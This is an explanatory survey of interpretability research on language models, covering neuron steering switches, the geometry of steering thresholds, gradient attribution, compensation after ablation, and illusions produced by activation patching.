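Suppressing the neurons that predict false answers hardly changes how often a model is right, but some other neurons have a dramatic effect when researchers push their activations far enough. *Leverage Is Not Reach* (Hongliang Liu, 2026) describes one neuron that makes a model answer English questions in Chinese and another that makes a model multiply instead of add. (Hongliang Liu, of Palo Alto Networks, is not the Liu who trained a small network on images with "dogs".) Gradient scores rank both neurons near the bottom, so attribution and steering identify different neurons as important.

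### Two switches

Steering neuron 347 in layer 25 of Qwen3-4B switches the model's answers from English to Chinese. For example, when asked "What is a computer?", the steered model explains in Chinese that a computer is a tool that performs tasks through electronic devices. The switch worked on all 12 test prompts, even when the prompts told the model to answer only in English.

The arithmetic switch is neuron 13312 in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. When this neuron is steered, the model completes "3+4=" with "3 × 4 = 12". It multiplies even when the prompt contains examples of addition. The language and arithmetic neurons only select which of the model's existing abilities it uses, while the rest of the network does the translating or multiplying.

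As a control, Liu steered ten random neurons from the same layer as each switch, with comparable strength. None changed the language or the operation, and the model kept writing fluent English or correct sums. With only ten neurons per layer, though, the 95% confidence interval for the share of neurons that act as switches extends to 28%.

The switch to Chinese begins with the first generated token, but the product never appeared within the first six tokens, however strong the steering. When Liu stopped steering partway through, the arithmetic usually went back to addition, but the Chinese usually continued because of the text already written. When an answer began in Chinese without any steering, the model continued in Chinese on 11 of 12 prompts.

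Some behaviours may have no such neuron. Liu steered 1,200 neurons in search of one that would make Llama answer in JSON, a structured data format, and found none. In a second search, Liu scored 57,344 neurons by how much they promoted an opening brace, but the best candidate produced valid JSON on only one prompt in four. Liu also applied the same analysis to several other behaviours, including refusing requests, and found that the steering strength required varied.

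### How a push turns the residual stream

Steering a neuron adds a multiple $t$ of its output vector $v$ to the residual stream $r$, which becomes $r + tv$. The RMSNorm before the next layer discards the overall size of the stream, so only its direction matters. For most neurons, $v$ is almost perpendicular to $r$, which makes $r$ and $tv$ the two short sides of a right-angled triangle. If $\theta$ is the angle between the new stream and $v$, then

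$$\cos\theta = \frac{g}{\sqrt{1+g^2}}, \qquad g = \frac{t\,\lVert v\rVert}{\lVert r\rVert}$$

Here $g$ is the size of the addition relative to the stream. At $g = 0$, $\cos\theta$ is 0. At $g = 1$, it is 0.71, and the stream has turned 45 degrees towards $v$. As $g$ grows, $\cos\theta$ approaches 1 and the original input matters less.

Measurements in six models matched this formula to two decimal places, which confirms that the vectors are nearly perpendicular. The rest of the formula follows from Pythagoras' theorem, so the match is not evidence about the models' behaviour. The empirical claim is that the output flips when $\cos\theta$ passes one threshold, and the text degenerates into repetition or nonsense when it passes another. A neuron can control the output only if the first threshold is lower than the second.

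For the language switch, the flip came at about 0.32 and the breakdown at about 0.84. For the arithmetic switch, the flip came between 0.3 and 0.4 and the breakdown again at about 0.84. These are absolute values, because both neurons work only when $v$ is subtracted. The lower threshold also depends on how many tokens are generated. At 0.28 the language changed at the first token, but at 0.20 the change took 96 tokens.

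To find the upper limit, Liu pushed 24 random neurons in each of several models until the text broke down. The third column below is calculated from the second using the formula. The last column is the participation ratio, roughly the number of dimensions that account for most of the stream's size.

| Model | Average $g$ at breakdown | $\cos\theta$ at breakdown | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
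| Mistral-7B | 1.79 | 0.87 | 184 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.65 | 0.86 | 18.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.62 | 0.85 | 7.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.46 | 0.83 | 25.3 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1.43 | 0.82 | 27.5 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.38 | 0.81 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.37 | 0.81 | 9.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.31 | 0.30 | 1.1 |

If a behaviour flips at 0.3, flipping it requires a $g$ of about 0.31. In a model that breaks down at $g = 1.5$, the limit is 0.83, so any push between 0.31 and 1.5 flips the behaviour while the text stays coherent. Gemma breaks down at $g = 0.31$, which gives a limit of 0.296, just below the flip, so its text becomes incoherent before the behaviour changes.

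Gemma's limit is probably low because its participation ratio is low. If one channel holds a value of 100 and all the others together have a length of 10, a push with a $g$ of 0.31 has a length of about 31, three times the combined length of the other channels. Massive activations can create this imbalance. But Phi-3.5-mini also has a low ratio and tolerates large pushes, and the correlation between the ratio and the limit across the eight models is not statistically significant.

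The difference between 0.296 and 0.3 is also far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, and the 0.3 comes from other models. A better reason to doubt that single neurons can control Gemma is that it normalises each MLP layer's output before adding it to the residual stream. Setting any of four neurons to extreme values never raised $\cos\theta$ above 0.19.

### Why a gradient can miss a switch

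A gradient describes the effect of a tiny push, while a switch needs a large one. Let $M$ be the model's score for the new behaviour minus its score for the usual one, so that the output flips when $M$ rises above zero. With $c = \cos\theta$, a rough formula for $M$ is

$$M(c) \approx M_0 + \alpha c + \tfrac{1}{2}\beta c^2$$

The gradient measures only the slope $\alpha$. Suppose that $M_0$ is −1, neuron A has $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 25$, and neuron B has $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$. Neuron A flips the output at $c = 0.28$, while neuron B would need $c = 1$, which is past a breakdown limit of 0.83. But ranking neurons by gradient puts B first and gives A a score of zero.

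Liu argues that real switches resemble neuron A. On this account, they write in directions that barely affect the next-token scores directly, and later layers amplify the change once it is large enough. The language switch ranked in the bottom few per cent by gradient. In a pool of 61 neurons, the arithmetic switch ranked last by gradient and first by curvature ($\beta$).

A comparison on a different behaviour gave a similar result. The first list contained the 20 neurons with the highest gradient scores, and included none of the four neurons already known to control the behaviour. For the second list, Liu compared activations on prompts with and without the behaviour, favoured neurons whose activations differed most, and excluded those whose output vectors were long relative to the stream. This list of 19 neurons included all four. The comparison is probably biased towards the second method,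 because Liu normally finds controlling neurons by contrasting activations.

Liu's other explanation is the length of the output vector $v$. Within a layer, neurons with longer output vectors tend to have higher gradient scores, and a fixed $t$ turns the stream further when $v$ is longer. High-ranking neurons are therefore more likely to wreck the text at any fixed $t$. But a longer $v$ also reaches the flip threshold at a smaller $t$, so length alone cannot explain why a neuron fails to control anything once $t$ is adjusted for length.

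The zero-slope explanation has problems too, some of which Liu reports in an appendix. The original fits combined pushes in both directions, which can hide a real slope. When Liu fitted only pushes in the direction that works, the language switch's first-token score crossed zero at about 0.25, close to the measured threshold, so its slope may not be negligible. The arithmetic switch takes effect only after several tokens, so a gradient for the next token may be measured too early. Liu also describes this neuron as writing directly along the direction that separates the two answers, which fits the explanation poorly.

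Curvature is no better for finding switches. Among 200 neurons in two Qwen models, some had up to six times the curvature of the Llama switch, yet none reliably changed the arithmetic. Liu's finding that gradients miss switches covers only the ordinary next-token gradient, not integrated gradients or RelP, which uses modified gradients.

### Predictions for fifteen new neurons

Liu concedes that the two-threshold rule is close to a definition, since "control" already means that the output flips before the text breaks down. The rule is useful only if one can predict the thresholds in advance. Liu predicted whether control was possible for 15 more neurons before steering them. The predictions were right for 11, but 10 of the 15 neurons were controllable, so always guessing "yes" would have been right for 10.

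The breakdown limits were off by 0.14 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. This result is more useful because the limit comes from the weights and one ordinary run of the model, while the flip threshold is estimated from the type of behaviour. Liu treats all four wrong predictions as consistent with the rule, for example by arguing that a neuron was too close to the end of the network to have any effect. Such after-the-fact explanations make the rule harder to refute.

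The work is also a preprint by a single author, who chose which neurons to present. The evidence is stronger for the two switches than for the general rule, because a program can check whether an answer is 7 or 12, and the random neurons had no such effect.

### Compensation after ablation

Ablating a component to find out what it normally does can understate its role, because later layers respond to the change. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied this in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a 7-billion-parameter language model from the Chinchilla family. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts.

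They compared each layer's direct and total effects on the logit of the predicted token. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to that logit while all other layers stay as they were. The total effect is the change in the logit when the layer is removed and later layers can respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though removing a layer also deprives later layers of information, which one would expect to make the total effect larger.

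In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the predicted token. Late MLP layers, which normally lower that token's logit, also lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. If a layer normally adds 10 to the logit, removing it would lower the logit by only about 3, so ablation would understate the layer's direct contribution. After ablations at layer 23 of 32, compensation accounted for 92% of the variance in the later layers' changes.

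McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to show that the same ablation result can have opposite meanings. A component outputs 5, and a later component responds in one of two ways:

| Later component | Output normally | Output after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies 5 only if the first component is missing | 5 + 0 = 5 | 0 + 5 = 5 |
| Always cancels the first component | 5 − 5 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

Ablating the component leaves the output unchanged in both rows, even though the component normally supplies the entire output in the first row and its contribution never reaches the output in the second.

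The 70% figure applies to whole layers on factual prompts. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that several model families also compensate for the removal of single attention heads. The compensation was incomplete and varied widely between prompts, and sometimes it more than made up for the missing head. One cause is the final normalisation, which makes every remaining contribution about 11% larger if removing a head shrinks the residual stream by 10%. Another is that a few neurons that normally suppress the predicted token suppress it less.

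Compensation, like redundancy, could explain why suppressing hallucination neurons changed so little. Recording how later layers respond to the suppression would help tell the two apart.

McGrath and colleagues had no firm explanation for why models compensate for damage that never occurs in use. Their model was trained without dropout, which would otherwise have been an obvious explanation. They guess that training itself occasionally breaks components, which would favour networks that tolerate the loss.

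More recent evidence suggests that later layers also counteract earlier ones in undamaged models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, these additions had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If both additions have the same length, the second layer cancels about a fifth of what the first one added. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average.

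Untrained models lack this pattern. In OLMo 7B, it was absent after 5% of training and had appeared by 21%. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that steering often requires extreme values partly because the next layer removes some of what the researcher adds. Measuring a neuron's contribution to its own layer can therefore overstate how much of it remains one layer later. GPT-2 and the Phi models did not show the pattern, so results on compensation may not carry over from one model family to another.

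### Paths that the model does not normally use

Compensation can hide a component's role, and steering can do the reverse by creating a role that the component does not normally have. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how with a network of three hidden units. For an input $x$, the units are $h = (x, 0, x)$, and the output is

$$y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3 = x$$

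Only the third unit passes the input on to the output. The first has no connection to the output, and the second is always zero. Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and patches in activations from a run on 5, but only along the direction in which $h_1$ and $h_2$ rise together. Their sum goes from 1 to 5, so each rises by 2, and the activations become (3, 2, 1). The output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, as if the researcher had changed the input. The change reached the output through the second unit, which is zero on every ordinary run, but the result makes the patched direction seem to store the input.

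The same thing can happen in a language model. Makelov and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on sentences where it must name the right one of two people. They searched one MLP layer for the direction that, when patched, most shifted the model toward the wrong name. Patching this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but patching the entire layer increased it by 8%, so the layer as a whole did not normally push the answer that way.

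The layer has 3,072 neurons but writes to only 768 channels, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions in its activation space cannot affect its output. When the researchers removed that part of the direction, the reduction fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. For a direction in the residual stream, the reduction was 140.7%, enough to reverse the preference, and it was still 127.5% after a similar removal. Patching can therefore find a real mechanism, but a successful patch does not prove that it has found one.

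Makelov and colleagues also show that edits to a layer's weights can work through such a dormant path. This would explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers where tracing had not located them.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the definition is so broad that even good explanations can count as illusions. They attribute the practical examples to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches. The three-unit network partly supports this objection. As Makelov and colleagues acknowledge, one can rotate its hidden layer so that the "illusory" direction becomes the one that carries the signal. They reply that no such rotation is possible within a single layer of a real transformer, where the signal and the dormant path are in different components.

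Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily an intervention can produce activations that a model would never produce itself. Suppose two neurons' values normally lie within a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin. Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are possible, but combining the first neuron's value from (1, 0) with the second's from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle even though each value is normal on its own. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but not if it activates a path that is normally inactive.

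Liu and Chen (*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, 2026) planted such paths in four language models to learn how to recognise the harmful cases. Because the paths were inactive on all the test prompts, the researchers could switch them off after a successful intervention to check whether its success depended on them. On a task in which the model chooses "he" or "she", interventions that worked through a planted path tended to stay closer to ordinary activations than those that worked through the normal mechanism. Keeping an intervention close to ordinary activations therefore doesn't guarantee that it uses the normal mechanism.

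A better test was to hold later neurons within their usual range on ordinary inputs and check whether the effect survived. This identified the false successes well when the planted path pushed individual neurons outside that range (AUROC 0.82 to 1.00), but was much less reliable when only the combination of values was unusual.

It is less clear how often this happens in unaltered models. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on later neurons leaving their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% in one test of singular and plural verbs. But that test excluded the main directions of normal activity from the search, which makes unusual paths more likely. Liu and Chen treat the cases only as candidates.

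### Forcing an output and causing it

Without steering, $\cos\theta$ is close to zero, so the language and arithmetic switches barely turn the residual stream towards their output vectors. Flipping the output at $\cos\theta = 0.3$ requires adding a vector almost a third as large as the whole stream. A neuron that can force an output at that strength does not necessarily cause the same output on an ordinary input. For example, when Qwen3-4B answers a Chinese question in Chinese, it may rely on other components that detect the question's language, and neuron 347 may play little or no part.

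One could test this by recording the neuron's activation on Chinese questions and copying that value, without amplifying it, into a run on an English question. If the answer stays in English, the neuron's ordinary activity is not enough to set the language. One could also hold the neuron at its average for English questions while the model answers a Chinese one. If the answer switches to English, the neuron is necessary for answering in Chinese. If the answer stays in Chinese, one would still have to check whether later layers had compensated.
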